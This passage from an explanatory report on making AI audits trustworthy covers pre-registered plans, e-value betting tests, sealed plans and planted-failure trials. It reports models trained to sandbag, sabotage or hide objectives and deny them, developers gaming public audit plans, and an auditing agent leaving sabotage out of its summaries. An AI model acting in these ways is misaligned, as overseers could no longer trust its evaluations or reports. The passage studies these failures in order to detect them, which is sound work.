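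Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show whether registration caused the drop. Every trial in the later group was both newer and registered, so any other change around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. The later trials compared treatments with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%), so a harder comparison doesn't explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more directly involved in running the trials. The 12 trials with other significant outcomes are perhaps the best evidence that registration mattered, because they show how much choice the later researchers had given up.

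The figures also suggest that if registration works, AI auditors will report fewer dramatic findings, and some people will take this to mean that the audits have become worse.

### Amending a plan that turns out to be wrong

Researchers can weaken a registration by editing it. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that a substantial share of registered trials changed their main outcome after the trial's start or completion date, and that these changes were associated with statistically significant results. But if a plan could never be changed, an auditor who found a mistake in it would have to follow it anyway.

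*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of a registered audit plan. Developers compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and often say the compressed version is as good as the original. Singh registered a plan to check whether published claims of this kind rested on large enough tests. The standard was a difference of at most two percentage points, and also "the claim's own margin when it states one".

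Singh's reading of the words in brackets changed the count of inadequate tests. Singh first applied the two-point standard to all 12 claims and found one inadequate test. After rereading the plan, Singh instead used the largest difference each source had measured as that source's own margin. This much stricter standard raised the count to five. Singh then set one claim aside for a separate reason, and the resulting count of four was public for ten days. On 31 July 2026 Singh signed a dated amendment. None of the sources had stated a margin in advance, so the words in brackets had never applied. The count returned to one, now out of 11 claims.

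Although an amendment made after seeing the results would normally be suspicious, this one is easy to believe because it follows the original wording and makes the finding less dramatic. Readers can check this because Singh kept the original text, the date of each change and all the earlier counts. Auditors should do the same, and state in each amendment whether anyone had already seen results. The episode also shows that, until someone rereads it, a single ambiguous clause can leave as much freedom as having no plan.

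One of Singh's experiments compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, to see whether the better method changed when only the random sample of text used for compression changed. The four combinations with larger models were expensive, so Singh registered a rule for deciding whether to run them. If they weren't run, the result would count as undecided, regardless of the first four results. Singh ran them, and the better method changed in five of the eight combinations, above the registered minimum of three. An auditor with a limited budget could register a similar rule for the expensive parts of an audit, so that the decision to stop early doesn't depend on whether the early results are welcome.

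Before registering, Singh had also seen some data from two pairs of models used in feasibility checks. The plan disclosed this and excluded both pairs from the main figures.

### Mistakes in the code

A precise plan doesn't help if the code doesn't follow it. Singh's plan required the software to try older test runs whenever the newest one didn't match, but the software tried only the newest. Another bug made it overlook results stored in a newer format. Fixing both raised the number of comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807. Singh found the bugs by rebuilding a few results from the written plan. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the mistakes.

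Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *Auditing the Audit* that such mistakes can create a whole conclusion. They checked safety benchmarks by editing the questions. A model's score should change when an edit reverses the right answer, but not when it only changes the layout. They tested two small models on five benchmarks, and seven of the ten verdicts changed after they fixed their code. These are some of the errors.

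- On two benchmarks, a change to the answer labels never reached the model, because the scoring code ignored the part of the file they had edited. The model would have looked perfectly stable.
- On a benchmark for stereotypes, one model scored 0.99, which looks like near-perfect fairness. The code was counting the stereotyped sentence as the right answer.
- On a benchmark for toxic text, the code looked for the two possible answers only among the 50 likeliest next words. Usually neither was there, so it fell back on the same answer every time. They had introduced this bug while repairing an earlier one.

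None of these errors was visible in the final numbers. Li and colleagues registered their plan on 19 April 2026 and amended it three days later. Because they found two of the bugs after registering, they labelled all their later analyses exploratory and confirmed nothing about any benchmark. This single case study, with 200 questions per benchmark, shows that registration alone doesn't prevent such errors, but it can't show how common they are.

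An auditor can reduce the risk by registering the code with the text after a complete trial run on an older model's transcripts. The registration should also include the exact settings. In one of Singh's tests, a model's accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23% to 57% when only the rule for extracting the final answer changed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which checks cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of error, notes that the effect of an error sometimes can't be measured because nobody can reconstruct the original settings.

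Li and colleagues recommend keeping a public log of bugs found after registration. Each entry records how the bug was found, which results it affected, what the wrong number looked like, how far the number moved after the repair, and whether the bug was there from the start or was introduced by another repair. For the audit of 2,000 transcripts, an entry might read: "Found on 3 May, when a reader noticed cut-off answers. 41 sessions affected. Eight flags before the repair, three after." Readers would then know that the repair had cancelled an alarm and could examine it more closely.

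### Thresholds for named dangers

AI developers already set some thresholds in advance. Their safety frameworks describe levels of capability in named areas, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions required at each level. This covers two items of the sample entry, the threshold and what follows an alarm. But many of the levels are described in words rather than numbers, so someone still has to decide whether test results show that a model has reached one.

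An open-ended assessment can't use a level of this kind, because it has no named capability to measure. It can instead use a number of flags or confirmed faults that would delay a release. A heading for surprising behaviour, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, gives the developer a place to report such findings, but readers would also need to know how many would have been too many, when the developer set that number, and what consequence it promised.

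Singh's audit suggests that people rarely fix a number in advance when nothing requires it. The audit covered 16 claims, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents, that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin set beforehand. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developers or researchers had measured afterwards. None of the sources released the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to repeat the comparison. This is a small sample from one part of the field, and the claims may well be true, but the task was much easier than an audit for unnamed failures because everyone knew what to measure.

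### Public plans and sealed plans

The most obvious objection to registration is that developers can use a public plan to pass the audit. They can train the model to behave well in the registered scenarios or to keep its anomaly score low. Thomas and colleagues didn't face this problem, because the companies that built the models they used had no stake in food diaries. Their method stops researchers from adjusting the analysis to suit the model, but an auditor also has to stop the developer from training the model to pass.

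An auditor can safely publish the false positive rate, the number of flags that raises an alarm and the consequence of an alarm, because these give a developer little to train on. Publishing the consequence also makes it harder to dispute later. If the inputs don't exist yet, the auditor can also publish how they will be chosen. For example, if the auditor registers a plan to sample scenarios at random from real requests made in the week after the plan's date, the developer can prepare only by making the model behave well in general, which the audit is meant to encourage.

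The auditor can seal the rest. The simplest method uses a checksum, like the one that identifies the model in the sample entry. The auditor publishes the plan's checksum before the run and the plan itself afterwards, so that anyone can check that the two match. Singh published checksums of the frozen list of claims for this purpose. If the checksum is strong enough, nobody can recover the plan from it or write a different plan with the same checksum. However, a developer could guess at the contents of a short plan and test each guess against the checksum, so the auditor should add a long random string to the file.

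A checksum doesn't show how many plans the auditor sealed. An auditor could seal 20 different plans, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and later open only the one that gave the preferred result. If the plans were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same trick with private registrations. They point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another registry, OSF, makes every registration public after a set period.

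Escrow deals with this better. The auditor deposits the full plan with a third party, such as a regulator or a research institute. The third party records how many plans it holds for each audit and publishes all of them on a fixed date. It can also read the plan before the run and send it back if it is vague. With a checksum alone, readers would discover an ambiguous clause only after the results were in. But escrow requires everyone to trust the third party not to leak the plan.

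If the developer can log the prompts, sealing protects the scenarios only until the audit begins. The next audit then needs new scenarios, which can come from the same pool if the pool is large and each audit uses only a small random part of it. A developer that audits its own model has a harder problem, because it employs both the people who train the model and the people who write the plan. It can keep the two teams apart, but outsiders would have more reason to believe the result if someone outside the company had held the plan, or at least its checksum, since before training finished.

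## Audits that choose each test after seeing the last

Under the registered plan for 2,000 transcripts, the auditor runs every scenario, whatever the first hundred show. This makes the audit easy to check, but it is a poor way to look for a failure nobody has named. Suppose a model has the weakness on drug doses described earlier, and the expert has time to mark only 50 answers. A random list of 50 questions will include two or three about doses, with about one wrong answer among them. After seeing that wrong answer, a sensible auditor would ask more questions about doses, but a fixed list doesn't allow it.

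Zhou and colleagues note that developers often test with just 10 to 50 cases and choose the later ones after seeing the earlier results. According to *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI models understand price charts, evaluators who pay for each query also routinely stop early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider's decision to withdraw the model.

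An ordinary p-value can be wrong if the auditor uses earlier results to decide when to stop or what to ask next. Suppose an auditor plans to collect 500 transcripts, but runs a 5% test after every 100 and stops at the first significant result. If nothing is wrong with the model, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With 20 evenly spaced tests instead of five, it is about 25%. If the auditor follows leads and 30 of 50 questions end up being about doses, the error rate over all 50 no longer estimates the model's error rate in ordinary use.

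### Betting against the model

The e-value is a measure of evidence that allows for both habits. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payout of a 1-unit bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give the auditor no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. A large payout is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

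For example, let the null hypothesis be that the model gets at least 90% of questions right in any group the auditor picks. The auditor bets on an alternative of 70%. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the probability of that answer at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90%:

- a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3;
- a right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

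If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the average factor is 0.1 × 0.3/0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1, and at any higher accuracy it is below 1. The auditor therefore can't expect to profit from a sound model, whichever group the next question comes from.

The running product is an e-process, so it is an e-value no matter when the auditor stops. Three wrong answers in a row bring it to 27. Four wrong answers and five right ones, in any order, bring it to about 23.

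If the null hypothesis is true, an e-process has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α (Ville's inequality). For a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the evidence reaches 20, so both of these sequences are enough to raise one. To see why, suppose an auditor always stops on reaching 20. If a sound model's evidence reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average evidence at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, but by definition an e-process has an average of at most 1 at any stopping time when the null hypothesis is true.

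The auditor can check the evidence after every answer, stop early, or continue past the planned end, but can't choose the starting point afterwards. A model that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 20% chance of giving three wrong answers in a row somewhere in 250 questions. An auditor who started counting at the first of those three would report evidence of 27. Losing most of the stake and starting again with a new one, without reporting the loss, is also choosing the starting point afterwards. A registered plan for this kind of audit therefore needs a log of every question from the first.

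Each bet must also be fair given the earlier answers. Suppose questions come in pairs, and a sound model gets both wrong 10% of the time and both right 90% of the time. A wrong pair multiplies the evidence by 9 and a right pair by about 0.6, so the average factor for a pair is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 1.44. The evidence against a sound model would then grow on average. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* avoids this by combining related items into one score and betting on that score.

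This freedom reduces power somewhat. A fixed 25-question test that raises an alarm at six wrong answers would have a false alarm rate of about 3% and would detect a group with 70% accuracy about 81% of the time. Six wrong answers and 19 right ones leave the e-process at only about 6, although it may have reached 20 earlier. The limit of 20 is also a little stricter than necessary. A wrong answer can raise the evidence from just under 20 to just under 60, so the real false alarm rate in this example is between 1.7% and 5%, even with unlimited questions. Setting a maximum length lowers the rate further, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this effect.

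### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues use bets like this to test the earlier null hypothesis for place-unknown audits, that every group with a share of at least ε scores q or better. They call it the model's null. Because this null covers every large enough group, the auditor can use the last answer to choose where to test next, and the bet stays fair.

The only condition is that the auditor picks a group first and then draws a question from it at random. A model that is right 95% of the time in every topic still gets some questions wrong, and an auditor who already knew which ones could ask only those.

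Taken literally, this null hypothesis is very strict because a group can be any set of inputs. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 1% of questions wrong. Combining those questions with four times as many that it gets right makes a group that covers 5% of use and has an accuracy of 80%, which counts as a failure mode when q is 90% and ε is 5%. An auditor can find such a group only by predicting which questions the model will get wrong, so in practice the test detects failures with a pattern that the auditor can learn.

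Even if the evidence never reaches 20, the model may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, the auditor's null, which is that this auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of m questions and then stay on failing groups. Evidence against the auditor's null means that the model passes this particular audit.

The bets are now reversed, so right answers increase the evidence. With q at 90% and an alternative of 95%, a right answer multiplies the evidence by about 1.06 and a wrong one by 0.5. The model needs at least 56 right answers to pass, even with no mistakes, and about 13 more for each wrong answer. These bets start only at question m. With a budget of 40, the model can fail after three questions but can't pass before question 95.

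Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do much better before question m. Two auditors could pick the same groups up to that point, after which only the first finds a failing group. Their results look alike until then, so a test that passes the model early for the second auditor would wrongly pass it just as often for the first. The chance of a correct pass before question m therefore can't exceed the allowed error rate. The two tests can run together without correction because their null hypotheses can't both be true.

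A pass certifies the model as a whole only if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failing group exists, the strategy eventually settles on groups that score below q. Some simple strategies meet this condition, such as sampling questions at random and fitting a good enough model of where the errors are. But the theorem holds in the limit as m grows and doesn't give a sufficient budget. A pass after 40 questions shows that this strategy didn't find a failure within that budget.

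How reassuring a clean result is depends on how well the testing strategy distinguishes sound models from faulty ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) illustrates this with made-up figures for adversarial testing. If a testing campaign produces harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rate for safe models is 85% and the rate for unsafe models stays the same, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5.

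### Trials on science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated a model's answers by giving each type of question a set probability of being answered correctly, so they knew where the failures were. They set q at 85%, ε at 5%, the error rate at 5% and the budget m at 40, with a maximum of 250 questions. In the three faulty versions, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, depending on the level of the question. In the sound version it was 92–96%. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%.

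The auditor was a program that retrained small neural networks after each answer to predict where the next errors would be. It wasn't given the subject of any question. It detected failure modes far more often than two auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor given the location of the fault did best, sometimes needing only 15 to 25 questions.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty models. These passes were formally correct because the auditors had rejected only the null hypothesis that their own strategy would find a failure. But Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could easily take a pass to mean that the model is robust. Better auditors also needed substantially more questions to pass the sound model.

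No method reported a failure mode in the sound version, but with only 100 runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test was also fairly easy. The program usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing one at random from a group. That couldn't cause false alarms here, because every question had at least an 85% chance of a right answer. But a real model that is sound overall will still get particular questions wrong nearly every time, and a program that learned to pick them could raise a false alarm.

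The second experiment used real data from an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on whether a patient was high priority. Eleven categories fell below q, which was set at 83%. Each category is only 3.6% of the comparisons, which is less than ε, but two failing categories together are large enough to count. The program received no list of weak categories, yet it sampled the less accurate ones much more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. Because the system had failure modes, this experiment measured power and not false alarms.

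In both experiments, the most powerful test added two things to the simple bet. It re-estimated the alternative after each answer, and it divided the stake among many possible starting points, because an auditor usually explores for a while before finding anything. In the earlier example, 20 right answers at the start would reduce the evidence to 0.007, and the auditor would then need eight wrong answers in a row to raise it to the threshold of 20. If the auditor had divided the stake equally among 50 starting points, five wrong answers in a row would be enough. However, a fault that shows up immediately would take six wrong answers in a row to detect, instead of three.

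### What the auditor still has to fix

The auditor can leave open where the failure might be, but has to fix in advance the minimum score q, the smallest group that counts, the error rate, the scoring rule and the alternative. To declare a pass, the auditor also has to fix a budget m. In the clinical notes example, a developer who could choose q after the audit could set it at 55%, and no category would fall below it.

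The scoring rule is the most important item for an unnamed failure. If the auditor decides that a strange answer counts as wrong only after reading it, the 10% limit on wrong answers no longer applies and the bet isn't fair. So the auditor can leave open where the bad answers are, but has to define what makes an answer bad before testing. At least in this form, the method suits place-unknown audits but not kind-unknown ones.

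The alternative doesn't affect the false alarm rate, provided the auditor chooses it before the answer it applies to, but it strongly affects power. This table gives the approximate number of questions needed for the evidence to reach 20 when q is 90%.

| True accuracy in the group | Betting on 70% | Betting on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 37 |
| 80% | 160 | 85 |
| 85% | The evidence tends to shrink | 245 |

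A group with 85% accuracy counts as a failure mode here, but an auditor who bets on 70% will probably never detect it. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, makes a related objection to testing by betting in general. Countless betting scores are mathematically possible, so researchers need to justify their choice by the goals of their study. An auditor could justify 70% by arguing that accuracy that low in any group would be reason enough to delay a release. Updating the alternative after each answer makes the initial choice less important, but the auditor then needs a fixed rule for the updates.

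### An anomaly score in place of the scoring rule

In a kind-unknown audit, the auditor could try counting a transcript as bad if its anomaly score is above a threshold. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, turn anomaly scores into e-values by comparing them with reference data. With n reference transcripts and a threshold fixed in advance, a simple version is

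e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores at or above the threshold)

if the new transcript reaches the threshold, and 0 if it doesn't. With 999 reference transcripts, nine of which reach the threshold, a flagged transcript gets an e-value of 100. If the reference and new transcripts are exchangeable, the average is at most 1.

The auditor can't multiply these e-values across transcripts. They all depend on the same reference data, so later bets aren't fair given the earlier results, and a single unflagged transcript would reduce the product to zero. Bashari and colleagues instead average e-values, which is valid however strongly they depend on one another. They average across repeated analyses of the same data, each with a different random split of the reference set. Their method uses a slightly looser kind of e-value that still controls the false discovery rate.

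Following leads can also cause false alarms. Suppose 1% of all normal transcripts reach the threshold, but 5% of normal coding sessions do. An auditor who bets that the flag rate is 5% instead of 1% will see a few flags in coding sessions, ask for more of those sessions, and reach evidence of 20 after about 70 of them, even though nothing is wrong. Each group needs its own threshold because an adaptive auditor is good at finding groups for which a shared threshold is badly calibrated.

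*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors a stream of texts or images for any change and can revise its score as the audit goes on. Before each new case, a program uses the earlier cases to propose a score that should be higher after a change. When the case arrives, the program wins or loses a bet according to the case's score minus the average score of a reference set. The program must not use the reference set to design the score.

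In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A version that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions learned to ask about atmosphere, and it detected the change sooner than every fixed-score monitor except one that had been given the true difference.

However, the guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality because it concerns only the average time until a false alarm. If that average is 1,000 transcripts, an audit of 2,000 would produce about two false alarms on average. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of a large reference set. Sets of 30 worked well in the experiments, but any error in the average of those 30 scores does not shrink as the stream gets longer.

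The method also detects differences of any kind, good or bad. In a hospital department, it detected an update to an AI system that drafts clinical notes. The drafts had become more concise, clinicians had to restructure them less often, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. An auditor can therefore replace the scoring rule with an anomaly score only if they accept the weaker conclusion that something has changed.

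### Paying for the search in advance

An auditor with 100 separate suspicions could keep an e-process for each, but can't just report the highest. If the model is exactly at the limit on all 100, and each bet is like the one in the first example, the chance that at least one e-process eventually reaches 20 is more than 80%.

The solution is to divide the stake among the suspicions beforehand. The total evidence is then

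E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₁₀₀E₁₀₀,

where the weights w add up to 1. The average payout of the whole portfolio is still at most 1 if nothing is wrong, so the auditor can raise an alarm when E reaches 20 without any further correction. With equal weights, one suspicion has to produce evidence of about 1,900 on its own, which takes seven wrong answers in a row instead of three. An auditor who puts 30% of the stake on a favourite suspicion and divides the rest equally needs four wrong answers for the favourite and eight for any other.

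When only one suspicion is right, the weighted sum weakens the evidence about as much as a Bonferroni correction would, but when several are partly right, their evidence adds up. Grosso and colleagues describe the same approach for a particle of unknown mass, spreading the weight over all possible masses. They point out that analysts usually search first and correct afterwards, whereas here they must say in advance what "elsewhere" includes. Because the weighted sum is itself an e-process, it accounts for repeated looks at the data as well as the many places searched.

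The auditor can reserve part of the stake for suspicions that don't exist yet. Half could go to the first suspicion, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. Suppose the third is that the model claims to have run tests it never ran. The auditor defines this fault in writing, sets the acceptable rate at the reference model's 0.2%, and bets on 0.6%, using only sessions that come afterwards. If the true rate is 0.6%, the evidence will reach the required level after about 1,950 sessions, compared with about 1,150 if this had been the only suspicion from the start. This gives a kind-unknown audit a valid way to follow leads, but somebody has to notice and name a fault before the auditor can bet on it.

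Nobody knows how to build a powerful e-value for an unnamed fault. Grosso and colleagues explain that the best e-value is the one that grows fastest under a specified alternative, and a search for anything unusual deliberately leaves the alternative unspecified. Spreading the stake over many alternatives only partly solves this, because the auditor still needs a family of alternatives to spread it over.

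In the earlier example of 1,000 equally common types of answer, the auditor could divide the stake equally among 1,000 faults, each of which makes the model give only one type of answer, a different type for each fault. The first answer multiplies one bet by 1,000 and wipes out the rest, so the total evidence is still 1. If the second answer is of the same type, the total rises to 1,000. The auditor can therefore detect any of these faults after two answers. But none of the bets covers a fault that changes only which users get which answers. With that fault, the second answer will almost certainly be of a different type from the first, and the auditor will lose the whole stake.

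## Planted failures as a test of the audit

An audit can have exactly the false alarm rate the auditor chose and still miss nearly every fault. For example, a program that ignores the transcripts and raises an alarm at random in 5% of audits has the planned false alarm rate of 5%, but it misses 95% of faulty models.

To measure misses, someone has to give the auditor a system with a fault the auditor doesn't know about. Repantis and colleagues did this for JANUS with simulated errors. Testing a whole audit, including the people who read the flagged transcripts, requires a planted failure, which is a fault someone deliberately puts into a system.

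### The 2010 blind injection

The best-known test of this kind comes from the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. Two American detectors called LIGO and an Italian one called Virgo searched for them from July 2009 to October 2010, before anyone had detected one directly. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed beforehand that a few members of the collaborations could secretly add fake signals. These members sealed a record of what they had done in an envelope. They were free to add nothing, so the analysts couldn't assume there was a fake to find.

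On 16 September 2010, the scientists on duty noticed a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. They knew it could be a fake but treated it as real. The collaborations alerted telescopes to look for an afterglow, searched for faults in the instruments, and estimated that random noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of 300 people and learned that the signal was fake.

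According to slides from LIGO (2017), the secrecy helped because it gave everyone a reason to doubt their first reaction. Scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be fake, and those who felt sure it was fake had to consider that it might be real.

The analysts seemed to have got two details wrong. They thought that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the planted signal described in the envelope was from a neutron star and a black hole in another part of the sky. The mistakes turned out to be in the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. Once these were corrected, the analysis gave the right answers. An AI audit can have the same problem. If the training meant to plant a fault doesn't work, the auditors will seem to miss a fault that isn't there,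 so somebody has to check that each planted failure is present before the trial.

LIGO's team could add a fake signal to the detectors or to the recorded data. An auditor has a similar choice. Training a fault into a model tests everything from the prompts to the final verdict. Adding ten faulty transcripts to the 2,000 takes much less work, but it tests only the score, the threshold and the readers, not whether the prompts would have brought out the fault.

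The physicists could also predict from theory what a real signal should look like. The first real detection, in 2015, came from a merger, much like the fake signal. Nobody has such a theory for unnamed failures in AI models.

### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2025 with the auditing game mentioned earlier. They trained a model with a hidden objective, to get high scores from the program that had graded its answers during training, and gave the model to teams who didn't know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders.

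This game is the closest of those described here to an audit by people who don't know what kind of failure to look for. But all four teams investigated the same planted failure, so the result shows more about differences between teams than about how many kinds of failure an audit would catch. The game also had no healthy models built to provoke false alarms, so a team that suspected every model of something would not have been penalized.

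*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true ability on a test. A red team trained two sandbagging models and three healthy ones, and gave some models of both kinds odd but harmless habits. A blue team of three or four people knew to look for sandbagging, but had to work out which models were doing it and on which tests.

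The blue team had the models' weights, their test transcripts, and, for comparison, a small model they knew to be healthy. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the activations. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models on a few correct answers, which can bring out hidden ability. To win, the blue team had to give at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each healthy model, and a referee had to find their evidence reasonably clear.

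These are the probabilities they gave.

| Model | What it really was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Healthy, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Healthy, but sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Healthy, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

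In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, and named Cedar as the one model fit for deployment. In the second, they were right about Cedar and Maple but had changed their correct verdict on Oak. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed the first phase's errors, because Cedar had the lowest probability of sandbagging of the five models. Any threshold low enough to catch both sandbaggers would also have flagged every healthy model.

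Both 49% probabilities are just inside the limit for a healthy model, and one was wrong. When the score is a person's own judgement, fixing the threshold in advance doesn't stop them from choosing a number on one side of it.

The harmless habits caused some of the false alarms. Double negatives, for instance, set off the detectors for deception in the activations. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one correct answer to the cybersecurity test would probably have exposed it, but the blue team had run out of time. The researchers warn that success after unblinding is not strong evidence that a blinded team could have won.

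Anthropic had better results with an easier target. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit, and used two healthy versions as controls. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the same settings as a real pre-release audit. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He was right about all five. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each healthy model. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

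The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It found clear examples of sabotage by the other two but left those examples out of its overall summaries, and those models' average scores were no higher than the healthy models'. Averages are a poor way to find rare faults, because if 1% of conversations score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07.

Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. One useful score measured unprompted bizarre behaviour, which is about as close as a named dimension can get to a general check for anything odd.

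The result also depended on what the saboteurs were compared with. Both healthy models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. Compared with that version, all three saboteurs and both healthy models would have had alarming average scores.

### A benchmark of 56 faulty models

Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench is much larger. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

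An AI agent gets one of these models and has to identify the planted behaviour. It can always chat with the model, and in some trials it also has a tool, such as one that reads activations. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful overall and sometimes lowered the success rate.

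Detection rates differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. When it could also read reports from a separate automated audit, it identified the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. A benchmark's designer could therefore raise or lower an audit's measured detection rate just by planting different faults.

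The method of planting a fault also affects the agent's success rate. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Both types cover the same 14 behaviours.

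AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, with no threshold for raising an alarm. It can also undercount successes. The models still have whatever faults the original model had, and an agent that discovers one of those gets no credit, even though an audit for unnamed failures is supposed to find such faults.

### Finding ten out of ten

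Suppose an audit finds all ten of ten independent planted failures. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this is p¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.74. An audit that misses about a quarter of such failures would therefore get a perfect score about one time in 20, and the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is only 74%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90% takes 29 detections out of 29, and at least 95% takes 59 out of 59.

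The same calculation gives very low bounds for the real trials. The table includes a red-teaming agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

| Audit | Planted failures found | 95% lower bound on detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 2% |
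| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 3% |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game. Bowman's false alarm rate is also imprecise. There were no false alarms on two healthy models, but the true rate could be as high as 78%.

Even these bounds assume that the failures are independent. The three saboteurs all came from the same model and had similar training, so an audit that catches one is more likely to catch the others. In AuditBench, each tool had 56 × 16 = 896 attempts, and the margin of error on the 35.5% success rate is between about 3 and 25 percentage points, depending on how independent the attempts were. It would be 3 points if they were all independent, and 25 if the agent always found some behaviours and always missed others, because there would then be only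 14 independent results.

### Planted and natural failures

A more basic problem is that planted failures include only those somebody thought to plant. The 74% bound would apply to new failures drawn from the same source as the ten, but nobody can randomly sample the failures that future models will have. If, for example, 30% of real failures resembled the planted ones, and the audit caught 74% of those but only 10% of the rest, it would catch about 29% of real failures overall.

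Planted failures may be unusually easy to find, because training a model intensively on one behaviour can leave obvious traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using small model organisms (models with a fault planted for research). They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, then tried to detect the quirks from the models' activations.

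Success at finding the quirks varied widely with the method used to plant them. Mixing examples of the quirk into the model's original training, the most realistic method, often made the quirk harder to find than adding them afterwards. Quirks that a model had learned by copying another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. An auditor who had tested a tool only on the usual kind of planted failure would have been too optimistic about it.

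Clumsy planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a planted model should remain as capable as the original and write as naturally. They compared 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens, a tool for reading activations, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In another example, the planting had trained a model to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked it to explain a decision got no explanation.

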